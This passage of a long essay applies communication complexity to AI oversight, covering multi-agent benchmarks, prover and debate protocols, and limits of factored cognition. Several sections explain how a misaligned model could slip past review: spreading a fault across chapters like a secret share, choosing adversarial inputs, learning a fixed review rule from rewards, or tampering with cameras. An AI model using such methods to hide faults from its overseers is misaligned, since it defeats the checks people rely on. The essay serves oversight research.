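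Letting the judge ask questions can greatly reduce communication in theory, but it sometimes made results worse in practice. In the finance tasks, Park and colleagues compared a coordinator who questioned one member at a time with a fixed order of speakers who each addressed the whole problem. For the two Qwen3 models, the fixed order was 17.8 points better when each member held one fact and 31.4 points better when one member held all but one of the facts. In the second case, nearly every member whose facts the team needed spoke, but the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only some of what the best-informed member knew. Replacing each question with an invitation to contribute removed the extra disadvantage in that case. Similarly, an officer who asks only about chapter 21's temperatures may never hear about its burst pressure.

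### When dividing the text helps

Language models often read long texts badly, so giving each worker less to read can improve accuracy more than dividing the task reduces it. Xu and colleagues tested this with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B found the value that went with a given key only 15 per cent of the time when it read everything at once, but every time when it read chunks of 16,000 tokens. Splitting the input also raised its accuracy from 9 to 57 per cent when it had to find a number by rank, such as the fifth smallest in a long list. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right 33 per cent of the time when it read the whole list.

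Chunking also improved question answering and summaries. In all these tasks, the workers' reports evidently contained enough of the needed information, and the main obstacle before chunking had been the reader's difficulty with the full text.

Only one of the six tasks looked different. In that task, the models had to name a masked character from a script with many speakers. Llama 3.1 70B was right 4 per cent of the time with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 17 per cent with chunks of 64,000, and 18 per cent with the whole script. Xu and colleagues conclude that clues in distant scenes have to be read together, so ρ_task dominates the loss.

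This is plausible, but they couldn't observe the three factors directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size. Smaller chunks also leave the manager with many more reports to combine, which could lower the score even if those reports held every clue. The model working on the undivided task failed more than four times in five, so division can't be the main reason the task is hard.

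### Enough information, wrong answer

A team can still fail when its members can share all their data. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 calculations on divided data to teams of 2 to 100 agents. The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files, for up to 100 rounds. The 1,620 runs used three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

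On average, 36.9 per cent of DeepSeek's agents submitted the correct answer, compared with 16.9 per cent for GPT-OSS and 8.2 per cent for Qwen3. DeepSeek's rate was 62 per cent on tasks that only require combining one result from each agent, such as finding the largest number. It was 35 per cent on tasks where agents mainly needed data from their neighbours, and 12 per cent on tasks such as sorting, where data from any agent may affect any part of the answer.

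That order matches what one would expect from communication theory, but the amount of data was too small for lower bounds to explain the failures. An agent's share averaged about 312 tokens, so a hundred agents would together hold about 31,000, a quarter of what each model could read at once. In most runs, every agent could have sent its entire share to all the others.

Three other problems appear in the execution logs from about 300 of the runs. In 37 per cent of these runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 30 per cent the agents ended with different answers, and in 29 per cent an agent received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

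Liu and colleagues also point out that on the simplest tasks DeepSeek scored 88 per cent for partial correctness but only 62 per cent for exact answers. They take this as a sign that the agents had nearly all the information but couldn't combine it. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the partial score on these tasks gives credit for answers close to the right number, and an agent that computed an average without the data from two other agents would also be close.

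Testing a single agent with all the data helps to separate the effect of dividing the data from the difficulty of the calculation. With data sized for two agents, GPT-OSS got 97 per cent of the simplest tasks right alone and 82 per cent as a team. With data sized for 100 agents, it got 20 per cent right alone and 10 per cent as a team. Working as a team halved the success rate at the larger size, but the calculation itself was already too hard for a single agent in four cases out of five.

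TeamGym contains a clearer example of a team failing to combine information. In the tax calculations, Park and colleagues gave some members all the necessary facts and others none. The team succeeded 69.9 per cent of the time when the members without these facts had no documents, but 21.2 per cent of the time when those members received documents and sent messages about them. When the researchers deleted those members' messages, left all the others unchanged, and asked the model to decide again, it was right 68.9 per cent of the time.

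The judge therefore had the necessary facts but lost track of them among irrelevant ones. The officer could face the same problem if twenty-eight reviewers fill their half-pages and only two have anything important to report. Park and colleagues couldn't tell whether the length or the content of the extra messages caused the harm.

Training can reduce such weaknesses. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to work in teams on financial questions, with a reward that depended only on the final decision. Its average score on annual reports with four-member teams rose from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent, even though these teams were larger than any it had trained on for that kind of report. More members spoke, but on these tests their messages didn't contain a larger share of the necessary facts.

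### Questions about every item and every pair

OOLONG (2025), a benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues, contains questions that depend on a whole collection of texts, such as which category is most common in a long list of questions. A model has to classify every item and then count. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 per cent.

These questions are easy to divide because each worker can classify its own items and report one total per category. The models' difficulty was in reading and counting accurately.

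In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added a version that asks for pairs, such as every pair of users who have both posted at least one question about a place. They also proposed a recursive method for answering these questions. The long text is stored in a programming environment, and the model writes code that searches it, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. On a measure that penalises both missing and wrong pairs, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.1 per cent when they read the text directly, and 58 and 23 per cent with the recursive method.

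The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users, so a thousand users form about half a million pairs. But whether a pair belongs on the list depends on one yes-or-no fact about each user. If each worker sees all of one user's posts, it can report that fact in one bit, and a few lines of code can produce the pairs from the resulting thousand bits.

A conflict between two chapters may not reduce to one label per chapter in this way, because whether a pressure is dangerous depends on the other chapter. So "every pair" describes how much a model must compute and write, but doesn't determine how much the workers must tell one another.

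### Did the length of reports set the limit?

Two Silo-Bench tasks allow a more direct comparison with the theory. In the checksum task, the agents compute the exclusive-or of all their numbers, which is a separate parity for each binary digit. Each agent needs to report only one number. In another task, the agents must find the exact number of distinct elements across all their sets. That count also shows whether any sets overlap, so this task is at least as hard as disjointness and needs long messages when the sets are large.

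DeepSeek's agents were right 6.1 per cent of the time on the parity checksum and 47.5 per cent on the sets. Liu and colleagues place both tasks in the easiest group because they classify tasks by the number of messages, which can stay small while each message grows. Each figure comes from only 18 runs, but if message length had been the obstacle, the bounds would predict a higher score on the checksum than on the sets. A better explanation is that one agent's mistake can make the checksum wrong, while it often makes no difference to the largest number in a list, which DeepSeek's agents found 93.3 per cent of the time.

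Report length did matter in one experiment, in which GPT-5.5 worked from divided documents on 53 legal tasks. Park and colleagues varied how long a message team members could send. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain, so length was no longer the main constraint at 128 tokens.

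However, this result is about messages in ordinary English. If a model can choose each token from about 100,000 possibilities, 32 tokens can in principle carry more than 500 bits, so a denser code might have removed the difficulty. Chu and Shen's agents used a denser code to send a lookup table that had seemed too long for their message limit.

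## Can an untrusted AI that sees everything lower the cost of checking?

The lower bounds for divided tasks assume that nobody has seen the whole input, but in AI oversight a model often has. The model that wrote the thirty-chapter dossier has processed all of it, and so could a second model that the licensing officer asks to look for faults. She can't trust either model, but she can ask for evidence that her reviewers can check. Complexity theorists call such an untrusted party a prover. The reviewers need about a million bits of communication to compute the inner product of two million-bit strings without a prover, but a few dozen bits are enough with two opposed provers.

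### Proving a conflict and proving its absence

A prover can show that two lists overlap by naming a common element, which takes about log n bits, or 20 bits for a directory of a million names. For the relief valve, the prover only has to write "the valve in chapter 4, the vessel in chapter 21", and two reviewers can confirm the conflict or dismiss a false alarm in minutes.

Proving that two lists share no name takes far more bits than proving that they share one. If two pairs from the fooling set for disjointness had the same certificate, Alice and Bob would also accept it after swapping Bob's sets, although at least one of the swapped pairs overlaps. Each of the 2ⁿ pairs therefore needs its own certificate, which takes n bits. To get its dossier approved, a model has to supply this longer proof, because the short proof of a conflict would not help it.

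Regular sets are again an exception. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes one way to prove that Alice's set and Bob's are disjoint, which is to give two disjoint sets, one containing Alice's and the other containing Bob's. If a valve opens at 5 bar and its vessel bursts at 6, "5.5 bar" is such a proof. One reviewer confirms that the valve opens below that pressure, and the other confirms that the vessel bursts above it.

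For some questions, even a positive answer has no short certificate. Suppose Alice and Bob each know some of the pipes in a plant with N junctions, and the officer asks whether the pipes connect all the junctions. Zhang (2026), in *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity*, proved that a prover needs on the order of N · log N bits to convince them that the answer is yes. Without a prover, Alice could settle the question by sending Bob about that many bits describing some of her pipes, so the prover saves at most a constant factor.

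### One proof and a random check

Provers help much more if Alice and Bob accept a small chance of error. In a Merlin–Arthur protocol, the prover gives both of them a proof before they toss coins and talk. Under the definition in *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (Gavinsky, 2026), some proof must convince them with high probability if the answer is yes, and every proof must fail with high probability if the answer is no. The total communication is the length of the proof plus the length of the conversation.

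Aaronson and Wigderson found a protocol of this kind for disjointness and inner product that takes about √n · log n bits. It turns the strings into polynomials. Take 1011 for Alice and 0110 for Bob, and write each string in two rows:

| | Alice, column 1 | Alice, column 2 | Bob, column 1 | Bob, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 1 | t − 1 | t − 1 | 2 − t |

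Each polynomial gives the entry in row 1 when t is 1 and the entry in row 2 when t is 2. Multiplying Alice's polynomials by Bob's, column by column, and adding the results gives

S(t) = 1 · (t − 1) + (t − 1)(2 − t) = −t² + 4t − 3.

S(1) = 0 and S(2) = 1 are the numbers of shared ones in the two rows, so the strings share a single one. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover sends S.
2. Alice and Bob draw a random number r.
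3. Alice sends the values of her polynomials at r.
4. Bob multiplies them by his own values, adds up, and compares the result with the prover's S(r). If they match, he adds up S over all the rows to get the answer.

Suppose the prover hides the shared one by claiming that S is zero everywhere. If r is 5, Alice sends 1 and 4, Bob's values are 4 and −3, and the total is −8 instead of the claimed 0. The lie would go undetected only if r were 1 or 3. In general, two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a random r almost always exposes a false one. Alice and Bob keep the numbers short by using remainders after division by a prime.

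For strings of a million bits, they can use 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a prime just above a million. The prover sends about 40,000 bits and Alice 20,000, and a false proof passes at most about 0.2 per cent of the time. Without a prover, they need about 500,000 bits even to be right two-thirds of the time.

The grid can also be rectangular. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the proof grows to about 400,000 bits, but Alice's report shrinks to 2,000 bits, well under half a page. A false proof now passes up to 2 per cent of the time. This trade-off may suit an overseer, because a model can easily write long proofs and ordinary software can evaluate them.

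The prover must not know r in advance. This is a problem when workers report only to the judge, because a worker who hides r from the prover also hides it from the other worker. According to *Equality, Revisited* (2015), avoiding shared randomness increases the communication this method requires to about n^(2/3) · log n bits. As with fingerprints, the officer can avoid the problem by drawing r herself after the proof arrives.

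Klauck proved in 2003 that Merlin–Arthur protocols for disjointness need at least on the order of √n bits. The argument removes the prover from a protocol whose proof has *a* bits and whose conversation has *q* bits.

- Alice and Bob repeat the conversation about a times with the same proof, until they accept a false proof with probability far below 2^(−a). This takes about a · q bits.
- There are only about 2^a possible proofs, so some single proof convinces them on at least a 2^(−a) share of the disjoint pairs.
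- They build that proof into the protocol. It now needs no prover, accepts this share of the disjoint pairs, and accepts hardly any overlapping ones.

Razborov showed that rectangles made up almost entirely of disjoint pairs are exponentially small, which rules this out unless a · q is of order n. So a and q can't both be much smaller than √n, though the officer can shorten the reports by accepting a longer proof, as with the 10,000 rows.

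### What more rounds add

In an Arthur–Merlin protocol, Alice and Bob toss their coins first, and the prover then fits its proof to the results. Theorists know little about the limits of such protocols. *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication* (Gavinsky, 2021) reported that nobody had a lower bound above order log n for any explicit function, meaning one that somebody has defined. For strings of a million bits, log n is only about 20. No larger bound seems to have appeared since, but that could change suddenly. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that in November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound for algebraic calculations that mathematicians had sought for decades.

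Longer exchanges with one prover can save far more communication than a single proof does. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, gives each of the million positions an address of 20 binary digits. Alice writes her string as a polynomial A in 20 variables whose value at each address is her bit there, and Bob writes his as B. The number of positions where both strings have a 1 is the sum of A · B over all the addresses.

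1. The prover states this sum. It also sends a polynomial g(t), the same sum with the first digit replaced by t.
2. Alice and Bob check that g(0) + g(1) equals the stated sum. They draw a random number r₁ and ask the prover to justify the value g(r₁).
3. The prover treats the second digit in the same way, then the third, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds, only the value of A · B at one random point is in question. Alice sends her value of A there, and Bob multiplies it by his value of B.

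A prover that starts with a false sum has to keep defending false values, unless a random number happens to make one of its later claims true. With the same prime as before, the chance of that is at most 0.004 per cent over all 20 rounds. The whole exchange takes about 1,600 bits, and Alice's own report is a single 20-bit number.

### When the calculation depends on human judgement

The sum-check protocol is a main ingredient in the proof of IP = PSPACE, a theorem Shamir proved soon afterwards. It means that one prover can convince a checker of anything a computer could work out using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. But the method evaluates the calculation at points such as an address whose first digit is 731,204. A reviewer who can judge whether chapter 4 is sound can't judge a point like that, because no chapter has such an address.

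*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every calculation with an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to verify them all.

They then show that one prover is enough when the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a share ε of the answers are wrong. Roughly, the prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers and proves that the list leads to its verdict. If the verdict is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong, so the checker can ask people a random sample of the questions. If ε is 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would include a false answer at least 95 per cent of the time, even in a list of a million. In the full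 protocol, the prover also has to prove that each question follows correctly from the earlier answers. For databases that a low-degree polynomial can represent, a second protocol needs only one query, whether or not the calculation is robust.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural because people make mistakes, and suggest creating it by asking several people the same question. This protects against random mistakes, but much less against a prover that lies about one item. If five people each judge 10,000 possible conflicts and the majority decides, the prover can hide one conflict by changing three of the 50,000 answers, and a sample of 300 answers would almost certainly miss them.

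### Two opposed provers

In a debate, the judge can use one prover to find the other's lie. Suppose a defender states the inner product mod 2 of Alice's and Bob's million-bit strings, and a challenger disputes it. This inner product is the parity of the number of positions where both strings have a 1. The defender states the parity for the first half of the positions, which also fixes its claim about the second half. If the overall answer is false, at least one of these claims is false, and the challenger picks that half. After 20 such steps, one position remains, and Alice and Bob reveal their bits there. The exchange takes 43 bits in total.

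The number of steps here grows with log n. The limits are unclear if the provers may exchange only a fixed number of short statements, regardless of input length. *The Landscape of Communication Complexity Classes* calls proving a lower bound for any explicit function in that setting one of the field's most notorious open problems.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the bits the judge reads. Both provers see the input and may write as much as they like. The debate query complexity of a function is the smallest ℓ for which some debate protocol lets a judge who reads at most ℓ bits of the input and transcript always reach the right answer, provided the prover arguing for that answer plays well, whatever the other prover does.

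Their main tool is cross-examination. A circuit computes the function through a series of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

1. The defender writes down the value of every gate.
2. The challenger points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the final gate if its value contradicts the defender's answer.
3. The judge reads the pointer, the value of that gate and its two inputs, and checks them.

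If the defender's answer is false, it must have written a wrong value somewhere, and the first wrong value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the answer is true and every value is right, the challenger has nothing to point to. The pointer takes log₂ of the number of gates, so the judge reads at most

log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits.

A circuit for the parity of a million bits has about three million AND and OR gates, since combining two bits takes about three. The pointer takes 22 bits, and the judge reads 25 bits in all. Inner product needs about a million more gates, but the judge still reads 25 bits.

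No form of debate can do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each position based on what she has read so far, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions she could possibly read. Parity depends on all million input bits, so she must be able to read any of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. If she can choose positions at random and err up to one-third of the time, she still needs at least 17.

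Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply cross-examination to the judge's own calculation in a longer debate. They show that order log n bits are then enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and some fixed advice for each input length. No problem outside that class can be decided by a debate with so few bits.

It is not known whether any problem with a small circuit needs noticeably more than log₂ n bits. A lower bound of log₂ n + 6 would imply that the circuit needs at least 8n gates, while the best result that the paper cites for an explicit function is about 5n. A newer result has probably beaten that. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that testing whether all the items in a list are different takes a network whose size grows faster than the list, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element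 distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) connects the result to ordinary circuits. This does not mean that debates need many bits, because a problem that needs a large circuit can still have a debate that needs few.

### When the challenger can't find the false step

Cross-examination relies on a challenger who can find the false gate. For parity, the challenger can recompute everything, but a long argument may contain a flaw that neither side can locate, which is a known difficulty for debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the challenger doesn't have to know where the flaw is.

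Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the defender must have misdescribed at least 17 of them, so a challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to reverse the conclusion, and the chance of finding it may be only one in 50.

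Fractional block sensitivity extends this to other ways of combining answers. A set of answers is a sensitive block if flipping all of them would reverse the conclusion. The challenger gives each answer a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the total weight, ρ, is as small as possible. This minimum ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. If the conclusion is false, the false answers form a sensitive block, so picking one answer with probability proportional to its weight finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 3.9 when there are 66 supporting papers, and it is 50 when there are 50.

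The challenger wins immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise it picks an answer, the defender breaks that claim down in turn, and after d levels a person judges the last claim. The protocol exposes a false conclusion with probability at least ρ^(−d). With a limit of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least one in 64, and about 295 repetitions raise it to 99 per cent. The full tree would contain 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. An older protocol also needs only one human judgement, but its provers must work through the whole tree.

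Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only question people and read their answers needs at least on the order of ρ^d human judgements. The bound applies to each argument separately, even when an honest challenger helps the judge. They argue that a limit on ρ is reasonable because a conclusion that depends on every one of many uncertain judgements deserves suspicion.

But "no conflicts in this dossier" is such a conclusion, because it is true only if every pair of figures is consistent. With 40 million pairs, ρ is 40 million. Under a low limit, even an honest defender with a faultless dossier would lose if it argued pair by pair. That argument is unnecessary if a challenger can find the conflict between valve and vessel, because it can name the two chapters and one check will confirm the conflict.

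### Judgements without a circuit

Suppose the officer asks whether the plant's remaining risk is acceptable. Cross-examination assumes a function fixed in advance, and nobody can write this one down as a circuit. The defender therefore has no gates to fill in, and the challenger has no agreed rule for showing that a step is wrong. The framework of Li and colleagues relaxes this requirement by fixing only the rule for combining answers and letting the defender propose the subclaims during the debate. People must still recognise whether true answers to those subclaims would settle the original claim.

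The judge must also be able to check any spot that a prover cites. A gate involves three bits, while a step such as "this corrosion rate is cautious enough" may depend on material from ten chapters. Ought's participants often disagreed about such steps when they saw them in isolation. A debate reduces this problem because the judge rules on only one step. If she is right about 90 per cent of steps, she could be right in 90 per cent of debates, whereas she would accept a sound five-step argument only 59 per cent of the time if she had to judge every step. But the figure for debates assumes that the disputed step is typical, and a dishonest prover will dispute the one she is most likely to misjudge.

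An opponent can still be honest and able without a circuit, since a model doesn't need one to notice that 8 bar is more than 6, but this is harder to guarantee. Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two equally able models, both with proper incentives and one of them truthful. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but they may also share the blind spot that let the fault into the dossier. The challenger can at least recompute every step of a calculation, but when the question is a judgement about acceptable risk, the officer has no comparable way to tell whether the challenger's silence means the argument is sound.

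## What would make an oversight task inherit the hardness?

A divided task needs long messages only if every known shortcut fails. The licensing officer can regroup the chapters, ask for particular figures, accept an estimate, rely on typical inputs, or have a model that has read everything point to the fault. Each shortcut fails under a different condition, which an observer can check by asking a question about the task.

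1. The split keeps matching parts apart. Inner product takes one bit per worker if matching positions go to the same worker, and about a million bits if Alice holds one string and Bob the other. Could somebody who doesn't know the answer regroup the material so that any items that might conflict reach the same worker?
2. The pieces of evidence are complements, and remain so after short reports. If they are substitutes throughout, workers who agree are also close to the fully informed estimate, as Frongillo and colleagues proved. Parity fails this condition because a single bit from Alice tells Bob all he needs. Once the workers have reported every figure the judge asked for, does the rest of one part still change what the rest of another part means?
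3. An approximate answer will not do. An estimate within a fraction ε takes about 1/ε² bits, however long the input is. Would changing one item reverse the right decision?
4. The inputs have the correlation that hardness needs, or somebody who gains from a failed check chose them. Disjointness takes about √n bits for independent lists and about n for the hardest related ones. Has anyone already removed the conflicts that are easy to find, or does the author of the parts benefit if the check misses one?
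5. No party with the full view can point a judge to the decisive spot. Two opposed provers reduce inner product from about a million bits to 43. Has anyone read everything who is able to find the fault, has a reason to name it, and can prove it to a judge who reads only that spot?

A short protocol usually exists if the answer to the question about condition 2, 3 or 4 is "no", or if the answer for condition 1 or 5 is "yes". But an estimate to within 0.1 per cent, for example, can still take a million bits. Even when a task meets all five conditions, proving a lower bound takes a reduction, like the one from disjointness to checking a stable matching.

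### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose the reviewers' reports always miss one kind of conflict, which occurs by accident in one dossier in 1,000. The officer will then wrongly approve about one plant in 1,000. But an author who knows about the gap and wants a dangerous plant approved can put such a conflict in every dossier. The error rate for that author's dossiers then rises from 0.1 to 100 per cent, even though the reports are as good as before.

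Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, draws this distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The usual method of training a neural network isn't designed to produce harmful models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find. But a misaligned model would look for any strategy that gets past its overseers, so blocking some of those strategies achieves little. In the second case, Shlegeris argues, one has to show that nobody is selecting for bad actions, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find, and it isn't enough to show that they are unusual.

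Hard inputs are easy to generate for the functions with linear lower bounds. Random strings are hard for inner product, and sets drawn from Razborov's distribution are hard for disjointness. Writing a believable dossier whose safety depends on such inputs may be much harder.

Selection also doesn't require intent, since the skew that Bowkis and colleagues expect from training on human approval could arise in a model with no plan to deceive anyone.

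An adversary's power depends partly on what it knows about the check. A short fingerprint for equality is safe only if the author doesn't know the random strings in advance. Mironov, Naor and Segev (2011), in *Sketching in Adversarial Environments*, studied what happens when the author does know them. Alice and Bob each see a long series of additions to and deletions from a set, keep only a short summary, and compare notes afterwards. The adversary chooses both series and knows any random bits that Alice and Bob share. To test whether two sets of up to K elements from a universe of N are equal, each summary then needs at least on the order of

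√(K · log(N/K)) bits.

For a million elements from a universe of a billion, that is about 3,200 bits, ignoring constants. One of their examples is plagiarism detection, where the suspected plagiarist wrote one of the documents. Drawing the strings after filing helps only while the offices still have the complete files, so it's too late once a monitor has deleted its logs and kept only summaries.

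Keeping the random choices secret may not be enough if the adversary can try many inputs. *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) considers a program that uses a fixed, hidden rule to compress a long list of numbers into k numbers, then estimates the list's overall size from them. An attacker who submits lists and sees only the estimates can defeat the rule after about k² attempts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a summary of 1,000 numbers, that is about a million attempts. A model trained against a fixed review procedure could be in a similar position, since each reward carries some information about what the reviewers noticed. Drawing a new rule for each review would prevent this attack, but would require summarising the material again each time.

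Short summaries are sometimes possible even against such adversaries. Many researchers had conjectured that when a stream contains deletions as well as additions, and later items can depend on earlier answers, a reliable summary needs memory proportional to the number of possible items. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. The fourth condition is therefore a reason to suspect hardness, but the hardness still has to come from the function being computed.

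When nobody is choosing the inputs, the amount of correlation limits how hard they can be. Bottesch and colleagues show that if a single report of C bits is enough for independent inputs, then on inputs with k bits of mutual information a single report needs at most on the order of

C · (k + 1)/ε bits

for an error rate of ε. If C is 20, k is 10 and ε is 10 per cent, the limit is about 2,200 bits, ignoring constants. Weak accidental correlation therefore can't turn a very easy task into one that needs a million bits. A model that writes both chapters isn't subject to this limit, because it can make them as closely related as it likes.

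### Secret sharing

Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, splits a secret into shares that are useless separately. To share one bit between Alice and Bob, a dealer tosses a fair coin and gives Alice the result as a 0 or a 1. Bob gets the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, but the two together reveal the secret.

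*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) extended this to n pieces, of which any k reveal the secret and any k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value, and gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. With one point, every secret remains equally likely, because exactly one line joins that point to each place on the axis. The scheme calculates with remainders on division by a prime, which makes the secrets exactly equally likely.

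A fault spread over several parts of a dossier could behave in the same way. Each part would look just as it does in a sound dossier, so even a perfect reviewer's opinion of one part would not help. But Alice and Bob can reveal the bit split between them by sending one bit each. Secret sharing therefore makes reports of opinions useless, but it does the same to reports of facts only if they have to be much shorter than the shares.

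Cryptographers study that situation because an attacker might learn a few bits about every share, for example by measuring a device's power consumption. In oversight, the judge is in the attacker's position, so if a scheme is secure against this leakage, the judge learns almost nothing from short reports. In *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, Nguyen (2026) proved that for large enough groups, one bit from every share reveals almost nothing when k is at least a certain fraction of n, very slightly below one-half. The best earlier result required k to be at least 0.668n. Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026) lowered the fraction to 0.489 in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*. These results hold for any rule for choosing the bit, so better instructions to the workers wouldn't help.

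Slightly longer reports can change the outcome. Nguyen cites an attack that needs only log₂ k bits per share plus a constant, or about nine bits plus the constant when k is 500, however long the shares are. Nguyen also proves that almost all rules for choosing the reports fail, even when each report can be as long as a small fixed fraction of the share. Without a well-designed rule, workers could therefore send far more than nine bits each and still tell the judge nothing. If the scheme uses a different number system, one well-chosen bit per share is sometimes enough to recover the whole secret.

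Inner product gives a two-share scheme that also keeps a secret bit hidden through a long conversation. The dealer draws two random million-bit strings whose inner product equals that bit. By the discrepancy bound, a conversation of 499,000 bits improves the judge's chance of guessing the bit by less than 2^(−1000).

Letting workers confer in small groups doesn't necessarily help. Kumar, Meka and Sahai (2019), in *Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing Against Colluding Parties*, used communication lower bounds to build secret-sharing schemes in which every message may depend on the shares of up to p people at once. The secret stays hidden as long as recovering it takes more than p shares and the total length of the messages is limited. So if a fault involves three chapters, giving every pair of chapters to some reviewer doesn't guarantee that short reports will reveal it. The shares in these schemes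 grow exponentially with p, so the schemes are impractical for large groups.

The relief valve example only partly resembles a shared secret. Neither 8 bar nor 6 bar looks wrong in its own chapter, but both figures are labelled, so an engineer knows to compare them. The valve and the vessel are also connected in the plant, where a pressure test would expose the conflict. A harmful fault has to take effect somewhere, and anyone who can test the parts together there doesn't have to rely on the reports.

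### Worst-case standards and the right to refuse

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, defends a worst-case standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He looks for training methods for which nobody can describe a plausible way that an AI would end up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He does this partly for practical reasons, because it's often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will usually behave, and simple extreme cases are easier to reason about. A method that works in those cases is also more likely to work on future systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding a method that appears to work at 25 to 50 per cent.

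Shlegeris compares this use of pessimism to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that is private under that assumption is also private in easier situations. Similarly, a protocol that works on every dossier works on ordinary ones, but a proof that no short protocol works on every dossier doesn't rule out a short protocol that works on ordinary ones. Under Christiano's standard, a communication bound can rule out a scheme if there is a plausible story about how the hard inputs arise. An officer deciding whether to use the scheme this year also needs to know how often those inputs will arise.

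She can also refuse any dossier that isn't in a form her reviewers can check locally. For example, she could require every chapter about a valve to repeat the burst pressure of the vessel the valve protects. One reviewer can then compare the two pressures without leaving the chapter, and a short equality test checks that the copied figure matches the original. The split no longer separates the figures that need comparing, because the author has put them in the same chapter. An author who wants to hide a conflict between them now has to write a false figure in a known place.

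This rule covers only the relations the officer thought to list, so it misses conflicts through any others. The required form may also be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short in a form an AI can judge but take too many steps for the AI to write out in a form people can judge.

Refusal can also mean giving up useful work. In one of Christiano's hard cases, an AI learns to predict the world by searching through many possible physical models. The search is too complex to break into pieces that assistants could do, and the finished model makes valuable predictions that people can't check. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors who use it, but an AI using it might find a plan that tampers with the cameras to make the results look good. Christiano rejects uncompetitive methods as well as unsafe ones, so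 by his standard refusal doesn't solve the problem. A regulator whose rules bind every developer could refuse more often, because no competitor could get ahead by accepting what others had to refuse.

### A single subproblem that can't be split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a single subproblem that doesn't divide well is enough to make factored cognition fail as a main strategy for alignment. He accepts that some problems divide well, such as those on a production line. But a scheme that keeps splitting questions has to split every part of the alignment problem, and the parts of those parts. If splitting any one of them loses a crucial consideration, the final answer may be wrong. Even if each of 1,000 subproblems independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being divisible, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them are.

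His evidence comes mainly from ordinary work. Companies struggle to coordinate, and in Ought's relays progress rarely accumulated from one player to the next. He expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, despite centuries of incentive to close that gap. Wentworth deliberately put the case one-sidedly, and other researchers have raised several objections:

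- Groups regularly achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answers that this often depends on some members doing large parts of the work, while factored cognition gives everyone a small task.
- Copies of one AI model could share a goal, which would remove much of the office politics that slows human organisations. He doubts that politics is the main obstacle, since small firms whose staff mostly share a goal still have trouble coordinating.
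- Developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and reuse it across every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepts this difference but wants to see it tested on people.

Communication bounds support Wentworth on the second and third points. The bounds hold even when workers are honest, have unlimited computing power and use the best possible procedure, so short reports fail on a hard subproblem however well the workers cooperate. The claim that some problems can't be factored began as an impression of office life, and the bounds prove it for particular functions and splits.

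However, that theorem doesn't cover his examples. Every player in the relays could read the whole problem. The lawyer and the owner can talk for as long as they like, and the relevant facts about the business would probably fit on a few pages. More likely, they struggle because the owner doesn't know which facts matter and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask. Better questions could fix that, but only more communication or a different split of the information can overcome a lower bound.

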